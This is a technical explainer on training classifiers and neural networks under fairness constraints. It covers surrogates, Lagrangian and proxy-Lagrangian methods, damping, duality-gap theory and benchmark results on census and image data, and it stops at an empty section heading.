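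One option is to leave the trained network unchanged and adjust its outputs. Narasimhan and colleagues applied split Frank–Wolfe to an image classifier with 55 classes, requiring each class's share of predictions to be within one percentage point of its true share. On test images, the unadjusted network exceeded this limit by 4.5 points. The adjusted classifier met the limit, and its error rose only from 43.7% to 44.8%.

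Another option is to mix whole networks by averaging their predictions, since averaging their parameters doesn't give the right result. *CG4AI* (Magnouche, Driouch and colleagues, 2026) does this with column generation, a technique for linear programs with too many variables to list. Each variable is the weight of one model in the mixture. The method solves the program for the models it has, uses the resulting multipliers to train one more model that would improve the mixture, and repeats. Unlike Frank–Wolfe, which moves by a preset step, column generation recomputes the best weights for all its models each time.

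In the loan example with exact parity, this finds the answer with three models:

| Models so far | Best mixture | Error | Multiplier | Next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Can't close the gap | – | Very high | Nobody in A, everyone in B |
| Two | 10/13 perfect, 3/13 new model | 14.3% | 0.48 | Repayers in A, everyone in B |
| Three | 4/7 perfect, 3/7 new model | 6% | 0.20 | None improves the mixture |

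With neural networks, the method is no longer guaranteed to find the best mixture. Training each new network is a non-convex problem, so failing to find a useful model doesn't prove that none exists. The constraints still hold on the inputs where the program enforces them, if it finds a mixture that satisfies them all.

CG4AI also poses a problem for fairness because it averages the models' outputs instead of drawing one model at random. A constraint can therefore hold for the averaged scores but fail for the decisions. In the loan example, applying a cut-off of one half to the averaged scores would bring back the 30-point gap, just as replacing the lottery with a cut-off does.

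Magnouche and colleagues mention fair lending as a possible use, but they tested only digit recognition and network routing. With 1,000 training images, mixtures of very small networks recognised 86% of test digits, compared with 71% for a single network and 61% for one trained with an augmented Lagrangian. The mixtures could contain up to 400 networks, so much of the gain may come from combining models rather than from how the method handles constraints. On the routing problems, the method found mixtures that met the capacity limits in most cases, but one case required training 986 networks and took 34 hours. Stochastic Lagrangian methods, which update a single network in small batches, avoid most of that computation.

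## Constraints on decisions that have no gradient

Training a network in small batches relies on gradients, which measure how each constraint changes when the parameters change slightly. A slight change usually leaves an approval rate the same. Suppose a network gives each applicant a score t and the lender approves everyone above 0. In group B, 60 of the 200 members score above 0, and the next highest score is −0.02. Raising every score by 0.01 leaves the approval rate at 30%, while raising every score by 0.03 increases it to at least 30.5%. As a function of the parameters, the rate is a series of flat steps. Its gradient is zero on each step and undefined at the jumps, so gradient training can't reduce a violation.

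Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* that Agarwal and colleagues avoid the need for a gradient by assuming a routine that finds the best classifier for weighted data. Without such a routine, developers usually replace the step function with a smoother surrogate.

### A model that meets the surrogate and misses the rate

There are three common surrogates for the step, which is 1 when t is above 0 and 0 otherwise:

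- linear: t itself
- hinge: max(0, 1 + t)
- sigmoid: 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Zafar and colleagues base their method on the linear surrogate, limiting the covariance between the protected attribute and the score. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025) show in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* that with two groups this covariance is the difference between the groups' mean scores, multiplied by the product of their shares of the data. In the loan example that product is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. For a linear model the covariance constraint is convex, so it is easy to train with.

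Equal mean scores don't guarantee equal approval rates, however. Take four applicants from each group:

| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 1, 1, 1, −3 | 3, −1, −1, −1 | |
| Approval rate | 75% | 25% | 50 points |
| Mean score (linear) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean hinge | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Mean sigmoid | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

The covariance is zero because one very low score in group A cancels three approvals. This model would also satisfy a limit of 15 points on the sigmoid version. The hinge gives the right difference only by luck. If group B's top score rose from 3 to 5, the hinge difference would be zero, but the approval rates would not change.

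*Fairness-aware Classification* by Zhang, Wu and Wu (2019) has a similar example, in which the linear surrogate difference is 0 and the true gap is 25 points. In another example, the surrogate difference is 0.5 and the true gap is 0, so a surrogate constraint can also rule out a fair model. This contradicts the claim by Zafar and colleagues that equal approval rates make the covariance approximately zero in a large enough training set. The covariance is approximately zero only if the mean scores are equal too.

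Zhang and colleagues propose using bounds instead. To limit group A's rate minus group B's, they replace the step with an upper bound for group A and a lower bound for group B. With max(0, 1 + t) and min(1, t), the bound for the eight applicants is 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2, or 200 points, although no true gap can exceed 100. The bound on group B's rate minus group A's is 100 points. For any model, the two bounds sum to at least 200 points, so no model can keep both below 100. Zhang and colleagues derive formulas that relate the bounds to the true gap, but the bounds remain very loose.

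### Why relaxed constraints can have so little effect

In *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) examine several of these surrogates and show that the linear one does not depend on the model's intercept, the constant added to every score. Adding 2 to all eight scores above leaves the covariance at zero, but group A's approval rate stays at 75% while group B's rises from 25% to 100%. The gap goes from 50 points in A's favour to 25 points in B's. A lender that changes the intercept to approve more or fewer applicants can therefore change the gap a great deal without affecting the constraint.

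The linear surrogate also works poorly with flexible models, which can satisfy the constraint by greatly changing the scores of a few examples while leaving almost every decision unchanged. Lohaus and colleagues trained flexible classifiers on 1,000 examples from the Adult income data, varying the fairness limit and the strength of regularisation, which keeps a model simple. With weak regularisation, tightening the fairness limit had no effect on the approval gap.

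A convex-concave surrogate tracked the true gap more closely but made the optimization problem hard to solve reliably. The pair of bounds from Zhang and colleagues often gave constraints that no model could meet. On a toy dataset, this happened whenever both limits were 1.13 or lower, which covers every limit a lender would want.

Their remedy, SearchFair, uses a surrogate to push the model in the right direction and the true gap to decide when to stop:

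1. Train a model to minimise its loss plus λ times a convex surrogate for group A's advantage.
2. Measure the true approval gap.
3. Raise λ if group A is still ahead, and lower it if group B is.
4. Repeat, halving the range of possible λ each time.

The surrogate keeps its sign, so a large enough λ can put group B ahead. Lohaus and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the true gap changes continuously with λ, so if the gap is positive at one λ and negative at another, it is zero at some λ in between. The conditions include a strongly convex training problem and almost no applicants exactly at the cut-off. The loan example doesn't meet these conditions, because group B's defaulters all cross the cut-off together.

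SearchFair was tested on six datasets with simple (linear) and flexible (radial basis function) classifiers, and each experiment was repeated ten times. It always brought the fairness gap very close to zero, and only the proxy-Lagrangian method of Cotter and colleagues matched it. Methods with a linear surrogate did reasonably well with simple classifiers on Adult and on Dutch census data but failed with flexible ones. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, they improved fairness little or not at all with either kind of classifier.

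On Adult, though, every method that achieved demographic parity did so by giving nearly everyone the same prediction. This may be due more to these classifiers than to the data, since Jiang and Nachum's reweighting nearly removed the violation on Adult with a modest loss of accuracy. Lohaus and colleagues also chose each model's other settings for accuracy alone. When they considered fairness too, the linear surrogates generally did better, but it was then unclear whether the constraint or the settings caused the improvement.

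### Making the surrogate steeper

Khatti and colleagues keep the surrogate in the constraint but make it much closer to a step. One of their surrogates is a ramp with rounded corners that rises from 0 to 1 between t = −0.5 and t = 0.5. They also multiply the score by a constant before applying the surrogate. For the eight applicants, using 5t instead of t in the sigmoid raises the measured gap from 12 points to 49, close to the true gap of 50.

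The stated guarantee for surrogates of this kind is that if every applicant's surrogate value is within γ of 0 or 1, and the surrogate gap is at most ε, then the true gap is at most ε + γ. This is slightly too optimistic. If everyone in group A has a value of 0.7 and everyone in group B has 0.3, then γ is 0.3 and the surrogate gap is 40 points, which gives a bound of 70 points, but the true gap is 100. The correct bound is (ε + γ)/(1 − γ). For a surrogate gap of 5 points and a γ of 0.01, both formulas give about 6 points, so the error hardly matters for a steep surrogate.

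Khatti and colleagues set a minimum ratio between two groups' approval rates and compared it with the ratio the trained model achieved. With the ordinary sigmoid, models fell far short of the target. With the score multiplied by 50, both the sigmoid and the ramp matched the target closely. At a ratio of 0.8, as in the four-fifths rule, training accuracy was 81.4% on Adult and 90.1% on law school data, and test results were similar.

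A steeper surrogate is nearly flat away from the cut-off, which brings back some of the original difficulty. With a multiplier of 50, the sigmoid's slope is 12.5 at the cut-off and about 0.002 at a score of 0.2, so only borderline applicants have much effect on the gradient. Khatti and colleagues report no trouble from this, but their main experiments used the whole dataset at each step and a more elaborate algorithm than ordinary gradient descent.

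Convex surrogates are still in use. *Accelerated Prox-Level Methods for Unknown Piecewise-Smooth Optimization II* (2026) uses two of them to test its algorithms on the COMPAS data. They replace a non-convex rule that keeps the groups' predicted positive rates within a factor of 0.9 of each other.

*Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, by Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), explains when minimising a surrogate objective with a fixed weight on fairness gives the same decisions as minimising the true objective. This depends on the combination of surrogates used for error and fairness, as well as on each one separately. For example, the logistic loss has a slope of ½ at the cut-off and the hinge has a slope of 1, so using the logistic loss for errors and the hinge for the approval gap in effect doubles the weight on fairness. The theory covers models that can represent any function,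 so its guarantee does not extend to linear models. It also takes the weight as given, so a lender with a 5-point limit still has to find the weight that meets it.

### The proxy-Lagrangian

SearchFair can find that weight when there is only one. Cotter and colleagues solve the problem for many constraints in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*. In the game between a model player and a multiplier player, only the model player needs gradients of the constraints. The multiplier player needs only the size of each violation, which it can compute by counting decisions. The surrogate therefore has to replace the true rate only for the model player.

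If vₖ is the true violation of constraint k and ṽₖ is a smooth surrogate that is never smaller, the two players have these objectives:

model player: minimise λ₀L(h) + Σₖ λₖṽₖ(h)

multiplier player: maximise Σₖ λₖvₖ(h)

The weights λ₀, λ₁, … are nonnegative and add up to 1. The multiplier player gains by moving weight from the loss to a constraint that the model violates, and by moving weight back to the loss when the model meets every constraint with room to spare.

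This game is no longer zero-sum, because the two players use different measures of the gap. Suppose the lender allows a gap of 5 points, and the current model has an actual gap of zero but a surrogate gap of 100 points. The model player is penalised for a violation of 95 points, while the multiplier player uses the actual gap, which is 5 points below the limit, and lowers the weight. If both players used the surrogate, the weight would keep rising and push an already fair model further in group B's favour.

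Equilibria are harder to find once the game is no longer zero-sum, because no efficient algorithm is known in general for computing a Nash equilibrium, the counterpart of a saddle point. Cotter and colleagues show that a weaker equilibrium is enough. It requires the model player to have low ordinary regret, measured against the best single model, and the multiplier player to have low swap regret. Swap regret compares what the player earned with what it would have earned by following a rule such as "whenever I put weight on the loss, put it on constraint 1 instead".

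The stronger condition is necessary because of how the method builds its lottery. It draws each round's model with probability proportional to λ₀, the weight on the loss in that round. Consider two rounds with two constraints:

| Round | All the weight on | Violation of constraint 1 | Violation of constraint 2 | Multiplier player's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The loss | +10 points | −10 points | 0 |
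| 2 | Constraint 2 | −10 points | +10 points | 0.10 |

The multiplier player gains 0.05 a round on average, and any fixed choice would have gained 0, so it has no ordinary regret. But the lottery contains only the first model, which violates constraint 1 by 10 points. The problem shows up in the swap regret, because moving the weight on the loss to constraint 1 would have gained another 0.10 in round 1, or 0.05 a round on average.

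The lottery violates each true constraint by at most the swap regret divided by the average of λ₀. For example, a swap regret of 0.005 and an average λ₀ of 0.5 guarantee violations of at most one percentage point on the training data. The lottery's loss is also guaranteed to be close to that of the best model that satisfies the surrogate constraints. If no model satisfies them, as with the loose hinge bounds above, there is no guarantee on the loss. Cotter and colleagues acknowledge that the loss guarantee is no better than the one for using the surrogate throughout, but they expect the method to do better in practice because the true constraints leave it more room to find a good model.

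The proof that the algorithm reaches low regret also requires a convex loss and convex surrogates. For neural networks, Cotter and colleagues run the same updates without a guarantee.

The method works for any limit on how often a model makes some decision, not only for fairness. One example, from the longer paper by Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, is churn, the share of decisions that change when a new model replaces an old one. Churn and demographic parity don't depend on the true labels, so a developer can measure them on unlabelled data.

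### From a hundred models to three

A lottery over every round could contain thousands of networks. Cotter and colleagues reduce it by saving T models during training, measuring each one's loss and true violations, and solving a linear program for the probabilities p₁, …, p_T:

minimise Σₜ pₜL(hₜ) subject to Σₜ pₜvₖ(hₜ) ≤ ε for every constraint k

The probabilities can't be negative and must add up to 1, and ε is the smallest violation for which a solution exists. With m constraints, at most m + 1 models are needed because the linear program always has a best solution at a corner of the allowed region. With T unknowns, a corner is a point where at least T conditions hold exactly. One of these is that the probabilities add up to 1, and at most m are limits on violations. The rest, at least T − m − 1 of them, must be conditions that pₜ = 0, which leaves at most m + 1 models in the lottery.

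Cotter and colleagues tested this on the Adult data with linear models and four constraints, one each for women, men, black people and white people. Among people with high incomes, each group's rate of positive predictions had to be at least 95% of the overall rate. They saved 100 models in each run. The table gives test results for the two groups whose rates fell below the limit under ordinary training.

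| Training method | Models in the lottery | Error | Women's rate, relative to overall | Black people's rate, relative to overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 1 | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Hinge for both players | 100 | 16.3% | 114% | 126% |
| Hinge for both players, reduced | 3 | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
| Proxy-Lagrangian | 100 | 14.4% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| Proxy-Lagrangian, reduced | 3 | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

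The hinge constraints overshot the target, which reduced accuracy. The proxy-Lagrangian came within a point of the target with the same error as ordinary training. Its reduced lottery met all four limits on the training data but narrowly missed two of them on the test data. The hinge versions had enough margin to meet all four on both.

Besides saving memory, the linear program lowered the error of both methods because it could drop poor models from early in training. In another experiment, on four corrupted versions of a digit-recognition dataset, it kept only one of the 100 saved networks, and that network had lower error on all four versions than the full lottery.

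### Boosted trees

*FairGBM* (Cruz, Belém and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to gradient-boosted decision trees. Gradient boosting fits each new tree to the gradient of the loss at every example. FairGBM adds the gradient of a surrogate constraint, then raises or lowers the multipliers according to the true violation. Its surrogate for a positive decision is log(1 + eᵗ), a smooth function similar to the hinge.

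With boosting, a lottery over models takes little storage, because the model after 50 trees is the first 50 trees of the final model. The lender can draw a number for each decision and use that many trees. Cruz and colleagues note that in practice the final model alone often does about as well.

The test of FairGBM used ACSIncome, a census dataset with 1.6 million rows. The aim was to miss the same share of high earners among women as among men, and the fairness score is 100% when those shares are equal. LightGBM is the unconstrained version of the same software. The times cover all training runs for each method.

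| Method | Fairness | Accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 74.6% | 81.1% | 4.6 |
| FairGBM | 99.3% | 81.7% | 9.9 |
| Exponentiated-gradient reduction | 93.8% | 81.6% | 99.4 |
| Grid search over multipliers | 65.8% | 81.8% | 43.8 |

The differences in accuracy between these four methods were not statistically significant. Each run of the reduction had only ten rounds. More rounds might have brought it closer to FairGBM's fairness, but would have taken even longer.

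The second test used more than 500,000 online applications for bank accounts, about 1% of them fraudulent. The bank could wrongly block at most 5% of legitimate customers, and the aim was to wrongly block the same share in each age group. FairGBM caught 65.9% of the fraud with a fairness score of 87.5%. LightGBM caught 61.1% with a fairness score of 66.6%, and grid search caught 23.7% with a fairness score of 98.4%. Cruz and colleagues left out the reduction because it returns yes-or-no decisions instead of scores, so they couldn't adjust its cut-off to meet the 5% limit.

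These results are strong, but the paper's claim that FairGBM inherits the theoretical guarantees of Cotter and colleagues is doubtful. FairGBM updates its multipliers by plain gradient ascent, which doesn't control swap regret. Its surrogate gap can also be smaller than the true gap, because FairGBM subtracts one group's surrogate rate from another's. For the eight applicants above, the surrogate gap for approvals is zero, but the true gap is 50 points.

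### Predictions that move the wrong way

Even a constraint that works as intended can have odd effects on individuals. *Group-based Fair Learning Leads to Counter-intuitive Predictions* (Nachum and Jiang, 2019) proposes that a person's prediction should move in only one direction as the slack increases. For example, someone whom the lender approves both under exact parity and with no constraint should not be refused at an intermediate level of slack.

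In experiments with linear models trained with hinge surrogates on three datasets, even the average prediction for a whole group often moved back and forth. On the Adult dataset, the average score for women sometimes fell while the share of women with a positive prediction rose. A developer who monitored only the scores would have thought the constraint was hurting women.

Nachum and Jiang found the same behaviour without surrogates, when they searched exhaustively for the best cut-off in each group using the true rates. In one of their constructed examples, the most accurate cut-offs under exact parity approve 75% of each group. With a slack of 25 points, the best choice approves everyone in the first group, and with a slack of 50 points it approves only 25% of them. Low-scoring members of that group are refused, then approved, then refused again as the slack increases.

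The example depends on some low scorers being more likely to deserve approval than people with higher scores. Nachum and Jiang prove that the reversals disappear if each score is the person's actual chance of a positive label, given their features and group, and the lender can randomise the cut-offs. They concede that practical systems often can't meet these conditions.

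## Training neural networks under constraints

A large neural network can take days to train, so a lender can't afford to retrain it every time the multipliers change. The usual approach is to train it once and adjust the multipliers along the way. Gradient descent–ascent is the simplest algorithm of this kind. Write x for the network's parameters, f(x) for the training loss and g(x) for the violation of a constraint, usually measured with a smooth surrogate. Each step uses one small batch of data:

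1. Measure the violation and update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ g(x)).
2. Update the parameters: x ← x − η_x(∇f(x) + λ∇g(x)).

The two η's are step sizes. The second update is an ordinary training step on a penalised loss, so a developer can use any standard optimiser, such as Adam. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a fixed penalty is the special case where η_λ is zero. They also suggest watching for a multiplier that never stops growing, which often means that no model can meet the corresponding constraint.

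### Why the multiplier overshoots

The loan example with lotteries shows what can go wrong. Suppose the model's only parameter is the approval gap, which can range from +30 to −40 points. As before, each point removed from the gap adds 0.2 points of error. The lender wants a gap of at most zero, so the correct multiplier is 0.2. In the table, training starts from the perfect classifier with a multiplier of 0, and both updates use a step size of 0.5. The last two columns add a form of damping explained below.

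| Step | Multiplier, plain | Gap, plain | Multiplier, damped | Gap, damped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | +25 points | 0.30 | +25 points |
| 4 | 0.49 | −1 point | 0.37 | +8 points |
| 6 | 0.41 | −26 points | 0.27 | −2 points |
| 8 | 0.13 | −27 points | 0.20 | −3 points |
| 10 | 0 | −7 points | 0.18 | −1 point |
| 12 | 0.02 | +12 points | 0.19 | 0 points |

The plain method closes the gap by step 4, but the multiplier is a running total of past violations and has reached 0.49 by then. It stays above 0.2 until step 8 and keeps pushing the gap further below zero. After that, the gap never settles and swings by about 20 points in each direction.

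The multiplier pulls the model back towards the limit, and upward curvature of the Lagrangian damps the resulting oscillations. This example has no damping because the Lagrangian is linear in the gap. In the earlier cosine example, the Lagrangian curves downwards. This amplifies the oscillations, which is why the plain method failed there.

### Two forms of damping that turn out to be one

Proportional-integral (PI) control comes from engineering, where it keeps a thermostat or a car's cruise control from overshooting. It adds a term to the multiplier's update:

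λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ g(xₜ) + ω(g(xₜ) − g(xₜ₋₁)))

While the violation is shrinking, the new term is negative and keeps the multiplier lower than it would otherwise be. With ω = 1, as in the table, the gap overshoots by only 3 points and returns to zero by step 12.

The augmented Lagrangian is a much older remedy, from 1969. It adds a squared penalty to the Lagrangian. For an equality constraint h(x) = 0, it is

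f(x) + λh(x) + (c/2)h(x)²

The gradient of the augmented Lagrangian is ∇f + (λ + c·h)∇h, where f is the training loss, h is the constraint violation, λ is the multiplier and c is the penalty weight. The parameters therefore respond to the current violation as well as to the past violations accumulated in λ. For an inequality constraint, the penalty has no effect once the model satisfies the constraint by a large enough margin. The classic algorithm minimises the augmented Lagrangian almost completely before each update of λ, but developers training a neural network usually take only one or a few gradient steps between updates.

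The squared penalty adds the missing damping. Near a solution, the total damping is a + cb², where a is the curvature of the ordinary Lagrangian and b is the slope of the constraint. In the cosine example with a limit of 0.6, a is −1.25 and b is 0.8, so x can settle at the solution only if c exceeds 1.25/0.64, or about 1.95.

Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, proved that the two remedies are equivalent. The proof for equality constraints takes a few lines. Let mₜ = λₜ + c·h(xₜ) be the total multiplier that the parameter update uses in the augmented method. Since λₜ = λₜ₋₁ + η_λ h(xₜ), it follows that

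mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + η_λ h(xₜ) + c(h(xₜ) − h(xₜ₋₁))

This is the PI update with ω = c. If the two coefficients are constant and equal and the starting multipliers match, both methods give the same parameters at every step, including with Adam.

Most fairness limits are inequalities, for which the result is weaker. The two methods then cut off negative values at different points in the calculation, so their paths differ. But if every constraint that binds at a solution has a positive multiplier, either both methods converge to that solution from nearby or neither does. With enough damping and small enough steps, the solutions they can converge to are exactly the well-behaved local solutions of the constrained problem. Plain descent–ascent misses some of these.

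A developer can easily break the conditions for this equivalence. If the developer updates the network several times between multiplier updates, only the first network update benefits from the squared penalty. Optimisers that use second derivatives also lose the benefit, and in both cases Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend using the augmented Lagrangian explicitly. Their theory also assumes smooth functions and exact gradients, whereas most networks aren't smooth everywhere and train on small batches. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that noise from small batches makes the multipliers fluctuate instead of settling.

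The amount of damping still needs tuning, because too much slows training and the minimum needed depends on the solution, which nobody knows in advance. The equivalence lets developers set ω with rules already in use for c, such as raising it whenever the violations stop shrinking.

### Why flexible models have a small duality gap

Damping helps training settle, but it doesn't tighten the ordinary multiplier bound. In the loan example, removing the duality gap required a lottery because group B's defaulters all looked alike. Chamon and Ribeiro showed in 2020 that a flexible enough model can nearly remove the gap without a lottery when the constraints are inequalities, and Barthakur and Chamon extended the theory to equalities.

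The argument depends on being able to splice two functions together. Take one model that approves all of group B's defaulters and another that rejects them all. A spliced model follows the first for some applicants and the second for the rest. Suppose the lender also knows each person's exact income, and no two incomes are the same. The spliced model can then approve the defaulters whose incomes fall in certain narrow bands, chosen to cover 3/7 of them. It has the same 6% error and zero gap as the lottery, but it always gives the same applicant the same decision. (Which defaulters get a loan is still arbitrary.)

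For splicing to work in general, the feature distribution must be atomless, meaning that no single set of feature values accounts for a positive share of the population. Lyapunov's theorem then guarantees that any two functions can be spliced so that the loss and all the constraint values mix in exactly the same chosen proportion. The achievable combinations of loss and constraint values therefore form a convex set, and the duality gap is zero.

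A real network can't reproduce every splice, so the theory measures how close it can get. Let P be the best constrained loss over the whole population, and D the highest bound that the multipliers give on the training data. With high probability,

|P − D| ≤ (1 + Λ)Lν + L·L_θ·R(ν) + (1 + Λ′)ζ

- ν is the average distance between the best spliced function and the nearest function that the network can represent.
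- Λ and Λ′ are the total sizes of the multipliers, the first for the spliced problem and the second for the network's.
- L and L_θ limit how fast the losses change with the predictions, and the predictions with the parameters.
- R(ν) is the furthest that a network which slightly breaks the constraints can be from one that meets them.
- ζ is the largest difference, over all the networks available, between a training average and the true average.

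If L is 1, ν is 0.01 and the multipliers add up to 0.2, the first term is 0.012. If they add up to 20, it is 0.21, so the bound is much looser when meeting the constraints adds a lot to the loss. A larger network lowers ν but usually raises ζ, which only more data can reduce.

The middle term comes from the equality constraints. With inequalities, one can tighten every limit slightly in the proof, and a model that meets the tighter limits also meets the original ones, but an equality has no tighter version. For the same reason, Barthakur and Chamon have to assume that the problem stays solvable if every target moves slightly in any direction.

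The bound also requires that the losses change at a limited rate as the predictions change, so it covers smooth surrogates but not approval rates themselves. The paper's fairness experiments replace the rates with sigmoids.

### What the bound leaves out

The bound compares two numbers, neither of which describes the network that training returns. A second theorem covers the algorithm, but it shows only that if a routine nearly minimises the Lagrangian in every round, the Lagrangian's average value over the rounds comes close to D. Barthakur and Chamon say that this doesn't establish whether any particular network meets the constraints.

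Even the correct multipliers aren't enough to satisfy the constraints, because several models can minimise the Lagrangian equally well, as in the loan example. Averaging the models from all rounds solves this in a convex problem, but averaging a network's parameters doesn't, so the theory usually relies on a lottery between models. *Stochastic Penalty-Barrier Method for Constrained Machine Learning* (Bosák, Kliachkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a result by Elenter and colleagues that does limit the constraint violation. But it applies to exact minimisers of the Lagrangian, which training a network rarely produces, and requires a condition that is hard to check.

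In practice, Barthakur and Chamon replaced the full minimisation with single gradient steps and still got networks that met their constraints. They also trained a network to fit every training image in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with one constraint for each class. The training errors of such a network are almost no help in identifying which classes it finds hard, but the final multipliers had a correlation of 0.89 with the classes' errors on test images. The network's accuracy was 75.2%, against 76.1% for ordinary training. A developer with a few large groups could use the multipliers to predict which group will fare worst on new data, though nobody has yet fully explained the correlation.

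### A benchmark on census data

Kliachkin and colleagues compared four constrained methods on US Census records from Oklahoma. The network had to predict which of 17,917 people earned more than $50,000, as 30.8% of white people and 20.7% of everyone else did. It had two small hidden layers and was not given race as an input. The constraint limited the difference between these two groups' average losses.

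Two of the methods use an augmented Lagrangian. The smoothed version, SSL-ALM, also pulls the parameters towards a running average of their past values, which steadies training. The other two work differently:

- Stochastic Ghost solves a small optimisation problem at each step, to find a direction that lowers the loss without increasing the violation too much. It repeats this on several batches, some of them large.
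- Switching Subgradient has no multipliers. If the violation on the current batch is below a tolerance, it takes a step to reduce the loss, and otherwise it takes a step to reduce the violation.

The table gives averages over ten runs. The gap is the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions, in percentage points.

| Method | Gap, training | Gap, test | Error, training | Error, test |
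|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 19.0 | 19.6 | 18.6% | 20.9% |
| Fixed penalty | 18.2 | 18.2 | 19.0% | 21.1% |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 16.6 | 11.6 | 21.0% | 24.4% |
| SSL-ALM | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8% | 22.3% |
| Stochastic Ghost | 16.4 | 17.2 | 23.0% | 23.9% |
| Switching Subgradient | 19.2 | 20.6 | 19.1% | 21.2% |

All the gaps remain large, mainly because the constraint was on losses rather than rates, and limiting one measure of fairness only weakly controls another. The paper contradicts itself on Switching Subgradient, saying in one place that it met the loss constraint best and in another that it put reducing the loss ahead of meeting the constraint. If the first account is right, the method equalised the groups' losses but left the gap in predictions unchanged.

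SSL-ALM gives the most convincing improvement. On the test data it also cut the average equalized odds gap from 31 points to 22, while adding 1.4 points of error. The plain augmented Lagrangian has the smallest test gap, but I would not count that as a clear win, because the groups' difference in predictive value (how often people with the same prediction really had the higher income) rose from 11 points in training to 44 on the test data.

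A second experiment used Virginia's records and five groups defined by marital status. Plain training broke the limit for widowed, divorced and never-married people. A fixed penalty met all the limits on the training data but eventually broke one on the test data, while the three constrained methods tested stayed within them. The losses were similar, and tuning the penalty had taken extra runs.

None of these methods has been proven to converge on the problem it was solving here. Kliachkin and colleagues reviewed the published convergence proofs and found none that covers a fairness-constrained network, which has inequality constraints estimated from samples and functions that are neither convex nor smooth. The proof for SSL-ALM, for example, covers only linear constraints. *A Modified Proximal-Perturbed Lagrangian for Non-Convex Non-Smooth Representatives of Fairness Constraints*, by Kim,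 Moon and colleagues, comes closer, with a proof that allows non-convex, non-smooth constraints. But the proof requires a smooth loss, exact gradients and multipliers that stay bounded, and its convergence rate is for an average over all the steps, not for the final model.

### The penalty-barrier method

In May 2026, Bosák and colleagues proposed a method for problems with so many constraints that a lottery could need too many networks. Their Stochastic Penalty-Barrier Method changes each multiplier by a percentage instead of a fixed amount. It first divides the violation g by a scale p, then multiplies λ by a factor φ′(g/p), which is

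- 1 + g/p if g/p is at least −½
- −p/(4g) if g/p is lower.

With p = 0.1, a constraint violated by 0.05 gives a factor of 1.5, and one satisfied with 0.1 to spare gives 0.25. To limit fluctuations from noisy batches, the method moves the multiplier only part of the way, for instance a tenth, which would turn these factors into 1.05 and 0.925. It also shrinks p for violated constraints, so their multipliers react more strongly. The network takes an ordinary Adam step, and, as in SSL-ALM, the method pulls the parameters towards their recent average.

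The factor φ′ is the slope of a convex function φ that replaces the constraint in the Lagrangian. φ acts as a quadratic penalty when the constraint is violated and as a logarithmic barrier when it is met by a wide margin. Because φ is convex, batch noise raises its average, so the method in effect enforces a slightly stricter limit. The limit tightens by at most the variance of g across examples divided by 2Bp, where B is the batch size. With a variance of 0.25, a batch size of 100 and p = 0.1, this is 0.0125. A model that meets the stricter limit also meets the original one, but its loss may be higher than necessary.

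Bosák and colleagues tested the method on two census datasets and two image collections, with constraints limiting the difference in loss between every pair of groups to 0.1. In the image collections, each class was a group. Each cell shows the average training loss over five runs and, in brackets, how far the worst pair exceeded the limit.

| Data | Constraints | Adam, no constraints | Penalty-barrier | SSL-ALM | Switching Subgradient |
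|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida incomes, 6 groups | 30 | 0.305 (0.210) | 0.350 (0.002) | 0.351 (0) | 0.623 (0) |
| Dutch census, 18 groups | 306 | 0.394 (0.497) | 0.470 (0.006) | 0.478 (0.003) | 0.669 (0) |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 90 | 0.161 (0.167) | 0.016 (0) | 1.380 (0) | 2.203 (0) |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 9,900 | 0 (0) | 0.001 (0) | 4.577 (0) | 4.587 (0) |

The new method and SSL-ALM are practically tied when the groups are made up of people. The large differences are all on images, and on CIFAR-100 they have little to do with fairness. The two rival methods had learned almost nothing there, since their loss was close to ln 100, or 4.605, which is the loss of a network that guesses among 100 classes at random. They met the constraints because they did equally badly on every class. Adam also met the constraints, because it fit all the training images.

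The CIFAR-10 result is better evidence, because Adam broke the limit there, while the penalty-barrier method stayed within it and had a lower loss. Bosák and colleagues suspect that the constraints stopped the network from concentrating on the easier classes. When they stopped damping the multiplier by averaging its updates, the loss rose from 0.016 to 2.117.

The comparison also favours the new method in one respect, because its settings were chosen from 360 combinations and SSL-ALM's from 100. Every figure in the table comes from the training data, with no test set.

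The running times are more useful for deciding whether constrained training is practical. With 9,900 constraints, a pass through the CIFAR-100 data took 2.26 seconds with the penalty-barrier method, 1.98 with SSL-ALM and 1.84 with a penalised version of Adam. With 100 constraints, the times were 2.20, 1.98 and 1.79 seconds. The constrained methods took at most 1.3 times as long as penalised training with 90 to 9,900 constraints. This makes sense because the 9,900 constraints are based on differences between only 100 class losses, and computing those losses takes far less time than running the network.

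Small groups are a bigger practical difficulty than the number of constraints. To measure every constraint at every step, Bosák and colleagues drew the same number of examples from each group, which left just four images per class in a CIFAR-100 batch. Unless the developer corrects for it, equal sampling also changes the objective by applying the inverse-frequency weighting described earlier. Bosák and colleagues chose not to correct for it in the census data, where Florida's largest group had 28,697 people and its smallest had 5,488, so each member of the smallest group counted about five times as much as a member of the largest.

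### A one-unit network that defeats every method

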